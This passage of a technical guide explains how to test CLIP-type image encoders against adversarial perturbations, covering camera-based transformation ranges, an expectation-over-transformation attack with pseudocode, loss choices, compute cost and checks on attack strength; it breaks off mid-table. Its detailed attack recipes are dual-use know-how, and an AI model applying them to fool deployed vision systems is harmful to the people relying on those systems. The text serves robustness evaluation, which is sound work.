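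Large hue shifts also destroy information that the model may reasonably use. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) collected web pictures of fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. Zero-shot accuracy for a CLIP ResNet-50 fell from 81.02% on the standard test set to 51.25% on these pictures, and the prediction for a yellow eggplant shifted towards "lemon". The unusual colours come from the objects rather than the camera, and the pictures may differ from the standard ones in other ways. Even so, a test that covers the full range of hue shifts will measure much the same weakness.

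### Ranges from camera measurements

The most defensible ranges are those measured on the device that will take the pictures. The tester photographs known images under the expected conditions, aligns each photograph with its original, and estimates the rotation, channel gains, blur and noise. The middle 95% of the estimates for each quantity can then serve as its range. The tester can measure noise directly from repeated shots of a motionless scene.

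Public datasets can stand in when the device isn't available. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes ImageNet-ES, for which a camera photographed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen, with the room lights on and off. Each picture in the test half has five automatic exposures and 27 manual ones per lighting condition, covering every combination of these settings:

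- ISO (sensor sensitivity) of 250, 2,000 or 16,000;
- shutter time of 1/4, 1/60 or 1/1,000 of a second;
- aperture of f/5, f/9 or f/16.

*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) added ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs of objects that emit no light, taken under more kinds of lighting with the same 27 settings.

This grid is too wide to use as T. Brightness varies by a factor of 64 with ISO, 250 with shutter time and about 10 with aperture, so the brightest combination is roughly 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, and many of the pictures must be nearly black or white. The automatic exposures are closer to what a phone would deliver. ISO is still a useful guide to noise. At equal brightness, a picture taken at ISO 16,000 has collected 1/64 as many photons as one taken at ISO 250, so its photon noise is eight times as large.

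Even automatic exposure can greatly reduce accuracy. *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES Diverse. The model's accuracy was 87.6% on the original pictures, but with automatic exposure it fell to 48.98% on ImageNet-ES and 37.65% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. When software instead picked the manual setting that gave the most confident prediction, accuracy rose to 82.45% and 61.13%, respectively.

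A drop of 39 points is far larger than mild colour jitter is likely to cause, so a tester can use such data to check a simulated T. If real photographs lower the encoder's accuracy by 39 points and T lowers it by 5, T leaves out most of the camera's effect. Im and colleagues argue that digital changes cannot fully reproduce sensor effects. Their evidence is that, in 13 of 14 comparisons, random changes of hue, saturation and brightness lowered the accuracy of methods that adapt CLIP to each incoming image. This is only indirect evidence about T, because a simulation could be accurate and still not help adaptation. A stronger, physical argument is that no later processing can recover detail once a pixel has saturated or collected too few photons.

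### How CLIP-type models respond without an attacker

Where no camera data exist, the tester can instead limit how much T may reduce clean accuracy. This requires knowing how each change affects encoders without an attack.

The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures artificially corrupted at five levels of severity. Wang and colleagues used its 15 standard corruptions, which include Gaussian and photon noise, four kinds of blur, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression. They found CLIP less robust than conventional models trained on ImageNet. The 15 corruptions do not include rotation or hue shifts, though a companion set, ImageNet-P, includes rotation, tilt and scaling. Zimmerli and colleagues used 19 corruptions in what they also called ImageNet-C, so their averages are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

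Several metrics compare models across such corruptions. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* uses three. Let E(f) be the error rate of model f on clean images, E_c(f) its error rate under corruption c, and g a baseline model, here CLIP ViT-L/14. Let F(f) be the flip rate, the share of corrupted images on which f gives a different answer from the one it gave for the clean image. Then

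- mean corruption error, mCE = average over c of E_c(f) / E_c(g);
- relative corruption error, rCE = average over c of [E_c(f) − E(f)] / [E_c(g) − E(g)];
- mean flip rate, mFR = F(f) / F(g).

For all three, 1 means equal to the baseline and lower is better. The flip rate needs no labels, which helps with private photographs, but it counts a change from a wrong answer to the right one as a failure.

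The study applied these metrics in six domains and used GPT-4o to choose suitable corruptions for each. It compared CLIP with a SigLIP model and ALIGN, a similar Google model trained on more than a billion image–text pairs, and found that the metrics often give conflicting results.

| Domain and model | Clean accuracy | mCE | rCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, CLIP | 74% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
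| Driving, SigLIP | 80% | 1.09 | 5.94 | 0.88 |
| Driving, ALIGN | 86% | 1.05 | 10.39 | 0.91 |
| Medical, CLIP | 97% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical, SigLIP | 59% | 3.42 | 0.99 | 2.47 |

On driving pictures, ALIGN makes about as many errors under corruption as CLIP and changes its answers less often, yet its rCE is ten times CLIP's. This is probably because rCE divides a model's accuracy loss under each corruption by the baseline's loss, which can be very small. Suppose the baseline loses 10 points under blur and 0.5 under a brightness change, while another model loses 10 and 5. The ratios are 1 and 10, so the second model's rCE is 5.5, although its average loss is 7.5 points and the baseline's is 5.25. rCE can also make a model look too good. In the medical row, SigLIP's rCE is slightly better than CLIP's even though it makes more than three times as many errors, because it was already wrong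 on 41% of the clean images and rCE subtracts those errors.

The difference C − C_T for each transformation, in percentage points, is easier to interpret than any of these ratios when choosing ranges. The study also names its corruptions without giving their strengths, so a tester can't use its results to decide where a range should end.

Zimmerli and colleagues do give ranges. They changed one property at a time, at random, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. They call this an "attack success rate", although no attacker chose the changes. For four CLIP models of size ViT-L/14, trained on different data, the losses were:

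| Random change | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Hue, full circle | 10.8–16.1% |
| Brightness | 8.7–15.0% |
| Contrast | 3.1–6.1% |
| Saturation | 2.2–4.1% |

Even near-greyscale pictures therefore reduce these models' performance only slightly. The models were much more sensitive to heavy corruption. On ImageNet-C, their performance losses rose from 5.4–10.4% at the lowest severity to 29.6–51.6% at the highest.

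The same paper concludes that networks learn tolerance for geometric and colour changes separately. In its experiments, three ResNet-50 networks trained on pictures covered with a mask of semi-transparent coloured polygons coped well with new polygon shapes and with a mask turned by 45 degrees, but poorly with new mask colours. This is a reason to test colour and geometry separately, though it is not direct evidence about CLIP or about rotating and recolouring the picture itself.

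Dahal and colleagues applied nine kinds of change to 13,312 web pictures and compared CLIP ViT-B/32's image vectors, rather than its labels, before and after. Noise moved the vectors furthest by a clear margin, while flips and changes of brightness and contrast moved them little. But their noise was strong enough to hide most of the picture, and their brightness change was at most 0.2, so the ranking depends as much on those ranges as on CLIP. At Kim and Um's noise level of 0.02 or less, noise might well rank near the bottom.

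### Limiting the loss of clean accuracy

With these measurements, the tester can widen each range until clean accuracy has fallen by a fixed amount, for example 2 points, and then check that all the transformations together lower it by no more than about 10 points. There is no agreed figure. For comparison, Athalye and colleagues measured 70.0% accuracy under their flat-image distribution, about 8 points below the same classifier's usual ImageNet accuracy.

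Some limit is necessary because a very wide T can make an attack look weak. Athalye and colleagues observe that wider distributions generally need larger perturbations. In their extreme case, the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, so no attack can succeed. With a fixed budget, widening T can therefore shrink the attacker's damage, C_T − R_T, while making the model useless. Reporting C_T beside R_T shows whether the damage is small because the model already fails without an attack.

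A limit on clean accuracy controls how much of the photograph's content T destroys, but gives little information about T's effect on the perturbation. A one-degree rotation barely lowers clean accuracy and can still stop plain PGD from working. T should therefore contain small changes as well as large ones.

The method is biased if the tester uses only one encoder to set the limit. Suppose encoder A loses 2 points at rotations up to 30 degrees and 2 points at noise up to 0.05, while encoder B loses 2 points at rotations up to 15 degrees and 2 points at noise up to 0.10. Suppose also that doubling a range quadruples the loss, and that the total loss is the sum of the losses from rotation and noise.

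| Ranges | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on A: 30° and 0.05 | 4 points | 8.5 points |
| Tuned on B: 15° and 0.10 | 8.5 points | 4 points |

Each encoder looks better on its own ranges, although the two are equally good overall. Real encoders also differ in this way. In tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, a CLIP model trained on Apple's filtered DFN-2B data lost fewer answers than EVA02-L-14 under hue shifts (10.8% against 11.5%) but more under brightness changes (9.7% against 8.7%). Changing only the strength of a distortion can also reverse a ranking. Under a faint pattern of circles, the DFN-2B model lost 15.0% of its answers and a model trained on MetaCLIP-400M lost 23.2%, but under the heaviest version they lost 87.7% and 83.0% respectively.

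Training data seem to be one cause. Tu and colleagues compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models on ImageNet photographs labelled by what is unusual about them. Models trained on LAION did better with unusual shapes, and those trained on OpenAI's data did better with unusual poses and backgrounds. As a group, CLIP models were stronger than conventional models on unusual colours but weaker on unusual poses and partly visible objects. If T consisted mostly of colour changes, it would therefore probably favour CLIP in a comparison with other kinds of model.

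To avoid the bias, the tester can base the limit on the average loss of several encoders trained on different data, preferably ones that aren't in the comparison. The images used to set the limit should be separate from the test images. The ranges should be final before the first attack runs, so that the tester isn't tempted to adjust them after seeing the robust accuracies.

### Which runs to make

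As well as running all the transformations together, the tester should run each one alone, with a perturbation computed for it, because a single transformation may account for nearly all of the apparent protection. In Kim and Um's defence, removing the geometric changes lowered accuracy on attacked images from 45.2% to 6.0%, whereas removing colour jitter lowered it by only 0.3 points.

The combined run is still the main result, since a camera tilts, blurs and recolours a picture at once. The single runs don't predict its result. One perturbation may survive rotation because it is smooth, and another may survive a colour shift because it avoids values near black and white, but there may be no single perturbation within the same budget that survives both.

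The third kind of run uses transformations that the attacker did not prepare for, such as perspective changes, motion blur or JPEG compression. Any T is a guess about the real camera, and this run gives some idea of what happens when the guess is wrong. An attack may well still work. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) computed perturbations to withstand only Gaussian noise, and they also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression much better than ordinary perturbations did. That experiment used conventional networks, so the tester has to repeat it for CLIP.

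If accuracy is much higher on the withheld transformations than on T, the attack depends on details of T that a real camera may not share. But the higher accuracy does not measure robustness, because an attacker who learned about the withheld transformations could include them. The tester should add them to T, recompute the perturbation and check how much of the accuracy gap remains.

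## Computing an attack that survives the transformations

Once the distribution of transformations T is fixed, the tester can compute perturbations meant to survive them. The standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which changes the image's pixels to raise the model's average loss over many transformations drawn from T. Athalye and colleagues introduced EOT in a somewhat different form from the one most robustness tests use now.

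### The original method

Their attacks were targeted. Given an image x and a target class y′, they looked for an altered image x′ that solves

maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y′ | t(x′)) ]

subject to E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε, with every value of x′ between 0 and 1.

P(y′ | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier assigns the transformed image t(x′) to the target class y′. The function d measures how different the two transformed images look, using straight-line distance in LAB, a perceptual colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour.

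A limit on an average distance is awkward to enforce, because no simple formula moves an image back inside it. They therefore turned the limit into a penalty:

maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ].

A larger λ penalises visible changes more heavily. At each step, the researchers drew new transformations, computed the gradient of the bracketed expression through them, moved the image in that direction and clipped it to valid pixel values.

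They tested this on the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, with a random target class for each image and the flat-image ranges described earlier. Over 1,000 test draws per image, the classifier returned the target class in 96.4% of draws and the correct class in 0.9%. For the unattacked images, it returned the correct class in 70.0% of draws and the target class in 0.01%. The attack's target rate varied little between images. Its standard deviation was 4.4 points, so for at least two thirds of the images, the classifier must have returned the target class in 90% of draws or more.

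The 96.4% doesn't correspond to any particular ε, however, because with a penalty each image gets a perturbation of a different size. The result therefore can't be compared with a robust accuracy at 4/255. The penalty also changes what happens when T gets wider and the attack needs a larger perturbation, for example to survive shifts and rescaling as well as rotation. The perturbation can then grow and become more visible, whereas with a fixed budget fewer attacks succeed.

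### A version with a fixed budget

To compare encoders, the tester needs to use the same budget for every image. The procedure below combines EOT with the PGD step for an untargeted attack on a CLIP-type model.

```
Input: image x (values 0 to 1), true class y, class sentences,
       budget ε, step size α, S steps, N draws, R restarts

 1  w_k ← text vector of class k, scaled to length 1, for every k
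 2  V ← a fixed set of selection draws from T
 3  repeat R times:
 4      δ ← random values between −ε and ε
 5      δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
 6      repeat S times:
 7          g ← 0
 8          repeat N times:
 9              t ← a new draw from T
10              u ← t(x + δ), resized and normalised for the encoder
11              v ← encoder(u), scaled to length 1
12              s_k ← v · w_k, for every class k
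13              g ← g + (gradient of L(s, y) with respect to δ) / N
14          δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
15          δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
16      round x + δ to multiples of 1/255
17      e ← share of V on which the model misclassifies x + δ
18  return the δ with the highest e
```

If N is 1 and T contains only "no change", this is plain PGD with restarts.

Mistakes are common at line 10. CLIP's preprocessing subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation, which is about 0.27 for OpenAI's models. The budget applies before this step. A tester who adds δ after it, still with ε = 4/255, allows pixel changes of only about 1/255, so the encoder will look more robust than it is.

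Line 16 rounds the pixel values because an image file stores them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If x comes from such a file and ε is a multiple of 1/255, rounding never takes the image outside the budget.

### The gradient through a rotation

Line 13 needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels, although the encoder only receives the rotated ones. For each pixel p of the rotated image, the software finds the point A⁻¹p in the original that lands on it. This point usually lies between pixels, so call it (i + a, j + b), where i and j are whole numbers and a and b are between 0 and 1. Bilinear interpolation then mixes the four surrounding pixels:

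t(x)_p = (1−a)(1−b)·x_{i,j} + a(1−b)·x_{i+1,j} + (1−a)b·x_{i,j+1} + ab·x_{i+1,j+1}.

The weights depend on the angle but not on the pixel values. For a given angle, the rotation is therefore multiplication by a fixed matrix M, with at most four non-zero entries in each row. Let G be the gradient with respect to the rotated image, which the encoder's software supplies. By the chain rule, the gradient for an original pixel q is

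∂L/∂x_q = Σ_p M_{pq} · G_p, or in matrix form ∇ₓL = MᵀG.

So each rotated pixel passes its gradient back to the four pixels it came from, in the same proportions.

If an image is rotated by 5 degrees about one of its pixels, the pixel 100 places to the right of that centre in the rotated image comes from a point 99.62 places across and 8.72 up or down in the original. The fractional parts are a = 0.62 and b = 0.72, which give the four weights 0.11, 0.17, 0.27 and 0.45. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the rotated pixel is 1, the four original pixels receive gradients equal to these weights.

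This is why EOT tends to produce smooth perturbations. A gradient that alternates in sign from one pixel to the next largely cancels when Mᵀ mixes neighbouring pixels, and the remainder has different signs at different angles, so averaging over angles reduces it further. A smooth gradient has similar signs at nearby angles, so more of it remains after averaging.

Blur and resizing are also fixed matrices, so the same formula applies. Changing the contrast around a fixed grey multiplies the gradient by the contrast factor, and adding constant noise leaves it unchanged. Clipping sets the gradient to zero wherever a pixel value falls outside the range from black to white.

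Rounding is more difficult because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. JPEG compression includes rounding, and conversion to hue includes a similar step. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced round(x) with round(x) + (x − round(x))³, which is close to the true function but has a usable slope. For x = 2.3, it gives 2.027 with a slope of 0.27. The test draws should still use real rounding, because cameras and websites do.

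Many image libraries apply rotations and colour changes to 8-bit images without tracking gradients. A simple way to check the gradient is to add a small, smooth pattern to the image and see whether the loss changes by the amount the gradient predicts.

### Draws, steps and step size

The gradient in line 13 is an estimate, and with few draws many of its signs are wrong. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value varies between draws with a standard deviation ten times its average. The sign of the average over N draws is then right with probability Φ(0.1·√N), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows this probability and the pixel value's average final shift in the useful direction when ε = 4/255. The calculation assumes the true gradient stays the same and the attack runs long enough to settle.

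| Draws per step | Right sign | Average useful change, steps of 1/255 | Average useful change, steps of 0.25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 1.0/255 | 2.6/255 |
| 5 | 59% | 2.0/255 | 3.4/255 |
| 20 | 67% | 3.1/255 | 3.8/255 |

With one draw per step and the larger step size, the attack uses only a quarter of its budget because the pixel value keeps moving away from the limit. The smaller step size largely fixes this, but it needs several hundred steps at one draw per step.

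Published measurements also show that the first few extra draws matter most. *DRIFT* (2025), which tests a randomised defence, compares 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 draws accounted for 6.3 of those points. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), however, five draws were much better than one, but ten were hardly better than five. That randomness came from a denoising model, so the result may not carry over to rotations. Most testers use a few dozen draws at most. Croce and Hein (2020) averaged 20 gradients per step in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack that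 averages 40.

In Sitawarin and colleagues' attacks on a conventional network that randomly transforms its input, doubling the draws lowered accuracy about as much as doubling the steps. With their best loss and 200 steps, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 62.5%. With 10 draws, going from 200 steps to 800 lowered it from 66.1% to 58.3%. Both work out to about 4 points per doubling of computation. Their attacks needed more than a thousand steps to level off, but their transformations were much harsher than a camera's. For a mild T, 20 draws and 100 steps are a reasonable start, and the tester should then increase each until robust accuracy stops falling.

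A sensible step size starts at about ε/4 and shrinks towards the end, so that the attack searches widely at first and then converges. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size automatically, starting at 2ε and checking progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best perturbation so far. With random transformations, though, the loss can rise just because a step drew transformations that are easy to attack, and the "best" perturbation may have scored well for the same reason. Measuring progress on a fixed set of sampled transformations avoids this.

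### Fresh draws and restarts

The gradient should use new random draws of the transformations at every step. A perturbation for a 224-pixel image has 150,528 free values, so it can succeed at 20 fixed rotations and still fail at the angles between them. When new draws take a lot of compute, reusing some of the old ones is a compromise. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views per step and reused up to 80% of them from the previous step.

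The draws within one step don't have to be independent. Instead of picking 20 random angles, the tester can space 20 angles evenly over the range and shift them all by one random amount, which covers the range better with no extra computation. Sitawarin and colleagues made a related change when attacking their defence, which applies its transformations in random order. Using the same order for all the draws in a step lowered accuracy under attack from 70.8% to 51.4%. If T applies its transformations in a fixed order, the attack already has this benefit.

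Restarts protect against an unlucky starting point, but the tester must choose among them using draws that are not used for the final score. Suppose three restarts produce perturbations that each fool the model in exactly half of all draws. If the tester tries each perturbation on 20 draws and keeps the best, its success rate on those draws will average about 59%. Line 17 therefore uses selection draws, and the reported score comes from separate test draws.

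### Averaging losses or averaging outputs

The procedure above computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The alternative is to average the model's outputs over the draws and compute one loss from the result:

- average of losses: (1/N) · Σᵢ L(s(tᵢ(x+δ)), y);
- loss of the average: L((1/N) · Σᵢ s(tᵢ(x+δ)), y).

Counting the draws of the transformations on which the model is wrong can favour a different perturbation from averaging the similarities over those draws. Suppose an attacked photograph of a dog is tested on two draws. On the first, the similarity for "cat" is 0.01 above that for "dog", and "fox" is 0.03 below "dog". On the second, "fox" is 0.01 above "dog" and "cat" is 0.03 below. The model is wrong on both draws, but in the averaged similarities "cat" and "fox" are both 0.01 below "dog", so the attack fails by that measure.

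If the system classifies one photograph at a time, the tester should average losses, because each draw then counts as it would in use. If the system combines several transformed copies before it answers, averaging outputs is closer to what it does. The defence that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked is of the second kind, with 20 draws per image. They compared four objectives, and after 800 steps with 10 draws each, three of them gave these results:

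| What the attack raises | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Average of the cross-entropy losses | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy of the average probabilities | 65.1% |
| Margin between the average logits | 58.3% |

Logits are the class scores before the softmax, so for CLIP they are the similarities times 100. The first row is the usual form of EOT, which can make a model look much more robust than it is. More draws didn't make this attack stronger. With 200 steps, accuracy was 74.8% with 5 draws and 76.1% with 20.

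Papers use the name EOT for both kinds of averaging, so the name alone is not enough to reproduce an attack. *Stochastic Security* (2020), for example, describes an EOT attack on averaged logits.

### The choice of loss and CLIP's temperature

Cross-entropy, −log p_y, is the usual loss. For a CLIP-type model with a factor of 100, its derivative with respect to the similarity of class k is

∂L/∂s_k = 100 · (p_k − 1) if k is the true class, and 100 · p_k otherwise.

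When the model is confident, p_y is close to 1, every other p_k is close to 0, and the gradient shrinks. With only two classes and the true one ahead by m, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p_y = 1/(1 + e^{100m}). This factor is about 0.05 for the dog photograph at the start, which has a lead of 0.03, and would be about 0.00005 with a lead of 0.10.

Rounding can make this worse. In 16-bit arithmetic, which many people use for large encoders, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the lead exceeds about 0.08. In 32-bit arithmetic, this takes a lead of about 0.17. When p_y reaches 1, the term that lowers the true class's similarity disappears, leaving only the tiny terms for the other classes. Schlarmann and colleagues first ran their attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo in 16-bit, then repeated them in 32-bit on the images where they had failed, because the higher precision gives a stronger attack.

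*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same problem in a defence called defensive distillation. Defensive distillation trains a network at a high temperature T_d and uses it at a temperature of 1, which makes the logits T_d times larger and rounds the gradient to zero. Dividing the logits by T_d makes the attack work again. Croce and Hein report a CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but APGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits reduced it to 41.2%. This is a reason for caution about the large robustness gains that *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports from training at high temperatures, because those gains are against gradient-based untargeted attacks, which saturation weakens.

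For plain PGD on CLIP, a small gradient usually does no harm. As *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) notes, attacks of this type use only the sign, and multiplying a gradient by 0.00005 doesn't change its sign. But EOT adds up gradients from many draws before taking the sign, so draws with small gradients have little effect on the result. The table gives the weight 1 − p_y of a single draw, again for two classes. A negative lead means the attack already works on that draw.

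| Lead of the true class | Factor 100 | Factor 10 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

With CLIP's own scaling factor of 100, a draw on which the attack already succeeds by a margin of 0.05 counts about 150 times as much as one on which it fails by 0.05. The optimisation therefore mostly improves the attack on rotations where it already succeeds, and does little for those where it still fails.

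The tester can use a smaller logit scaling factor to compute the perturbation, without changing the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) rescales logits in this way. But the factor can also be too small. With 1,000 classes and a factor of 1, all the probabilities are close to 0.1%, so the attack pushes the image away from the true class without pushing it towards any particular other class. A factor of around 10 is a sensible starting point.

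The margin loss avoids the choice:

L = max_{k≠y} s_k − s_y.

The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, always compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class, and gives every randomly drawn transformation the same weight. CLIP's factor of 100 would only multiply this loss by a constant, so the loss can use the unscaled similarities. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) prevents vanishing gradients in ordinary classifiers by using cosines, which stay between −1 and 1, and CLIP's similarities are already cosines.

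A useful variant caps the margin at a small value κ, such as 0.02:

L = min( max_{k≠y} s_k − s_y, κ ).

Once the attack fools the model under a sampled transformation by a margin of more than κ, that sample stops contributing to the gradient, and the rest of the budget goes to the other samples. This suits mean accuracy, which doesn't depend on the size of the margin.

The evidence on which loss is best is mixed. Croce and Hein ran APGD on 43 conventional networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. Average robust accuracy was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. But on the nine randomised defences they tested, cross-entropy was slightly better than DLR every time. They suggest that it helps to keep lowering the model's confidence after the first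 error, since the next draw may be harder to fool. Sitawarin and colleagues found the margin and cross-entropy about equally strong once both used average logits. None of these networks was a CLIP model. The safest course is to run both losses and, for each image, keep the perturbation that is stronger on the selection draws.

Schlarmann and colleagues attacked CLIP using two losses, cross-entropy and a targeted form of DLR, with 100 steps each and no random transformations. Their formulas give the classifier's outputs as plain cosines, without the factor of 100, so anyone repeating the cross-entropy attack should check whether the code includes it.

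The third option is the image-vector loss, the label-free objective given earlier. It has no softmax to saturate, but it uses the perturbation budget less efficiently. In the dog example, the similarity for "cat" has to rise by 0.03 relative to "dog". If the two text vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their difference has length 0.45, so moving the image vector by 0.03/0.45 ≈ 0.07 along that difference is enough. The moved vector would still have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original. The image-vector loss may move the image vector much further, but in a direction that leaves "dog" ahead. It also needs more computation, because every draw requires an extra forward pass to compute v(t(x)) from the clean image.

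### Cost

Each draw in each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the encoder. With 100 steps, 20 draws and 3 restarts, that makes

100 × 20 × 3 = 6,000 passes per image, or 6 million for 1,000 images.

Plain PGD with 100 steps and one start needs 100 forward and backward passes per image. A GPU that manages 500 such passes per second would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete a run of 6 million. A study of five encoders, each with one combined run and six runs on single transformations, would take almost five days. Repeating every run with a second loss function would double that.

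Scoring with 100 test draws per image adds 100,000 forward passes, which is under 2% of the total, so there is little reason to use fewer draws.

If 20 copies of an image don't fit into memory together, the tester can process them one after another and add up the gradients, which gives the same result but takes longer. The tester can also save time by stopping early on images that the attack has clearly beaten. One rule would be to stop once the model misclassifies the image on all of 100 selection draws. A single misclassification isn't enough, because the model might classify the image correctly on the next draw.

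### Software

Three open-source packages implement EOT. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a Python library with a wrapper called ExpectationOverTransformations, which averages a classifier's predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations. The library's other attacks, including PGD, can then use these averages. In an untargeted attack, the library moves the image away from the model's own prediction unless the tester supplies the true class. If that prediction was wrong, the attack can push the image towards the correct class.

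AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's package, has a "random" mode that runs APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, averaging 20 gradients per step. This mode is meant for models with random output, so the tester has to put the draw from T, the resizing, the encoder and the comparison with the text vectors into one function that returns class scores. As Sitawarin and colleagues point out, AutoAttack's components usually stop at the first misclassification, which for a random model may occur on only one draw. The tester should therefore score the images AutoAttack returns on many test draws rather than rely on the accuracy it prints.

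Sitawarin and colleagues have also published their own code, which includes the attack on average logits and differentiable versions of many transformations. They wrote it for ResNets, and the part of their attack that changes how gradients flow through a ResNet's blocks would need rewriting for a vision transformer.

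## Testing whether the attack was strong enough

When an attack fails on an image, either no perturbation within the budget works or the attack missed one that does. Robust accuracy counts the image as correct in both cases, so a weak attack inflates the score. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-attacked nine defences that adjust the image or the network at prediction time. All nine were less robust than their original papers had reported. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 69.7% to 33.7% for one defence and from 51.0% to 3.7% for another.

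Random transformations make a weak attack harder to notice. The loss jumps up and down from step to step even when the attack is working, so a stalled attack looks much like one making progress. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends EOT for defences that transform their input at random, and EOT became the usual test for them, but it can also be too weak.

### Plain EOT against a stronger attack

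Sitawarin and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence. Their defence, described earlier, draws its random transformations from a pool of 33 types. They searched automatically for the settings that made the defence most robust, then ran several attacks on 1,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette (16/255) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (8/255) |
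|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Plain EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Their improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, a tester using only plain EOT would have reported 70.8% robust accuracy for a system whose true figure is at most 6.3%. On CIFAR-10, the results of the two attacks differ by only 4 points, so plain EOT working well on one dataset does not show that it will work well on another.

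AutoAttack did badly partly because it usually stops at the first misclassification. Even when the researchers counted a single misclassification at any point in the four attacks as a success, AutoAttack failed on 77.3% of the Imagenette images. Its "random" mode had almost no effect, leaving 88.6% of the images correctly classified.

The improved attack uses the margin loss on average logits and the fixed order of transformations described earlier, and it also changes how gradients pass through the network. Each block in a ResNet adds its output to its input, so the gradient returns both through the block and through a shortcut around it. The skip gradient method halves the part that comes through the block. It was designed to help perturbations transfer from one network to another, and here it lowered accuracy after 800 steps from 58.3% to 51.7%. Three other techniques for transfer attacks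 made the attack weaker.

The largest gain came from momentum, which lets each step use gradients from earlier steps as well as the current one. Momentum does across steps what extra draws do within a step, at no extra cost. Because the best momentum constant varied from one setting to another, the researchers used an optimiser called AggMo, which keeps several running sums with different constants μ_b and averages them:

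v_b ← μ_b · v_b + sign(g), for b = 1, …, B

δ ← clip( δ + (α/B) · Σ_b v_b, −ε, ε ).

These two lines can replace the update of δ in the EOT procedure above, and they work for any encoder. With a constant of 0.99, v_b can grow to 100, so the step size α has to be smaller than in plain PGD. AggMo without the new loss lowered accuracy to 23%, while the new loss and the skip gradient method, without momentum, lowered it only to 51%.

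### Gradient variance

Sitawarin and colleagues explain these differences by the variance of the gradient between draws. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after S steps of gradient descent shrinks in proportion to

1/S + σ/√S,

where σ² is the variance of the gradient estimate. If σ is large, the second term dominates, and halving the error takes four times as many steps. An encoder's loss isn't convex, so this is only a guide, but in their experiments the attacks with lower variance were generally the stronger ones.

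They measured the variance of the gradient's signs when the gradient is computed from a single draw. A variance of 1 would mean each sign was positive as often as negative, so a single draw would give no information about the right direction. For plain EOT, the variance was 0.97, so the gradient for a typical pixel value has its more common sign in only about 59% of draws. Using the same order of transformations throughout a step lowered the variance to 0.94, which raises that share to about 62%. This small change accounts for the fall from 70.8% to 51.4% reported earlier.

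Before starting a long run, a tester can measure how often the gradient signs agree across draws from T by computing the gradient for perhaps 100 draws at the same δ. If the signs agree little more than half the time, the attack needs more draws, momentum or both.

### Exact and approximate gradients

An attack can also fail because its gradients are wrong rather than noisy. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) applies the real transformation to the image but computes the gradient through a substitute. The substitute may be a small network trained to imitate the transformation, or the identity function, which passes the gradient back unchanged.

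BPDA is meant for steps that have no useful gradient, but the original evaluation of the BaRT defence used it for most transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and compared the alternatives on Imagenette, using EOT with 40 steps at 16/255.

| Gradient | Accuracy, 21 differentiable transformations | Accuracy, 26 transformations, some not differentiable |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 88.1% |
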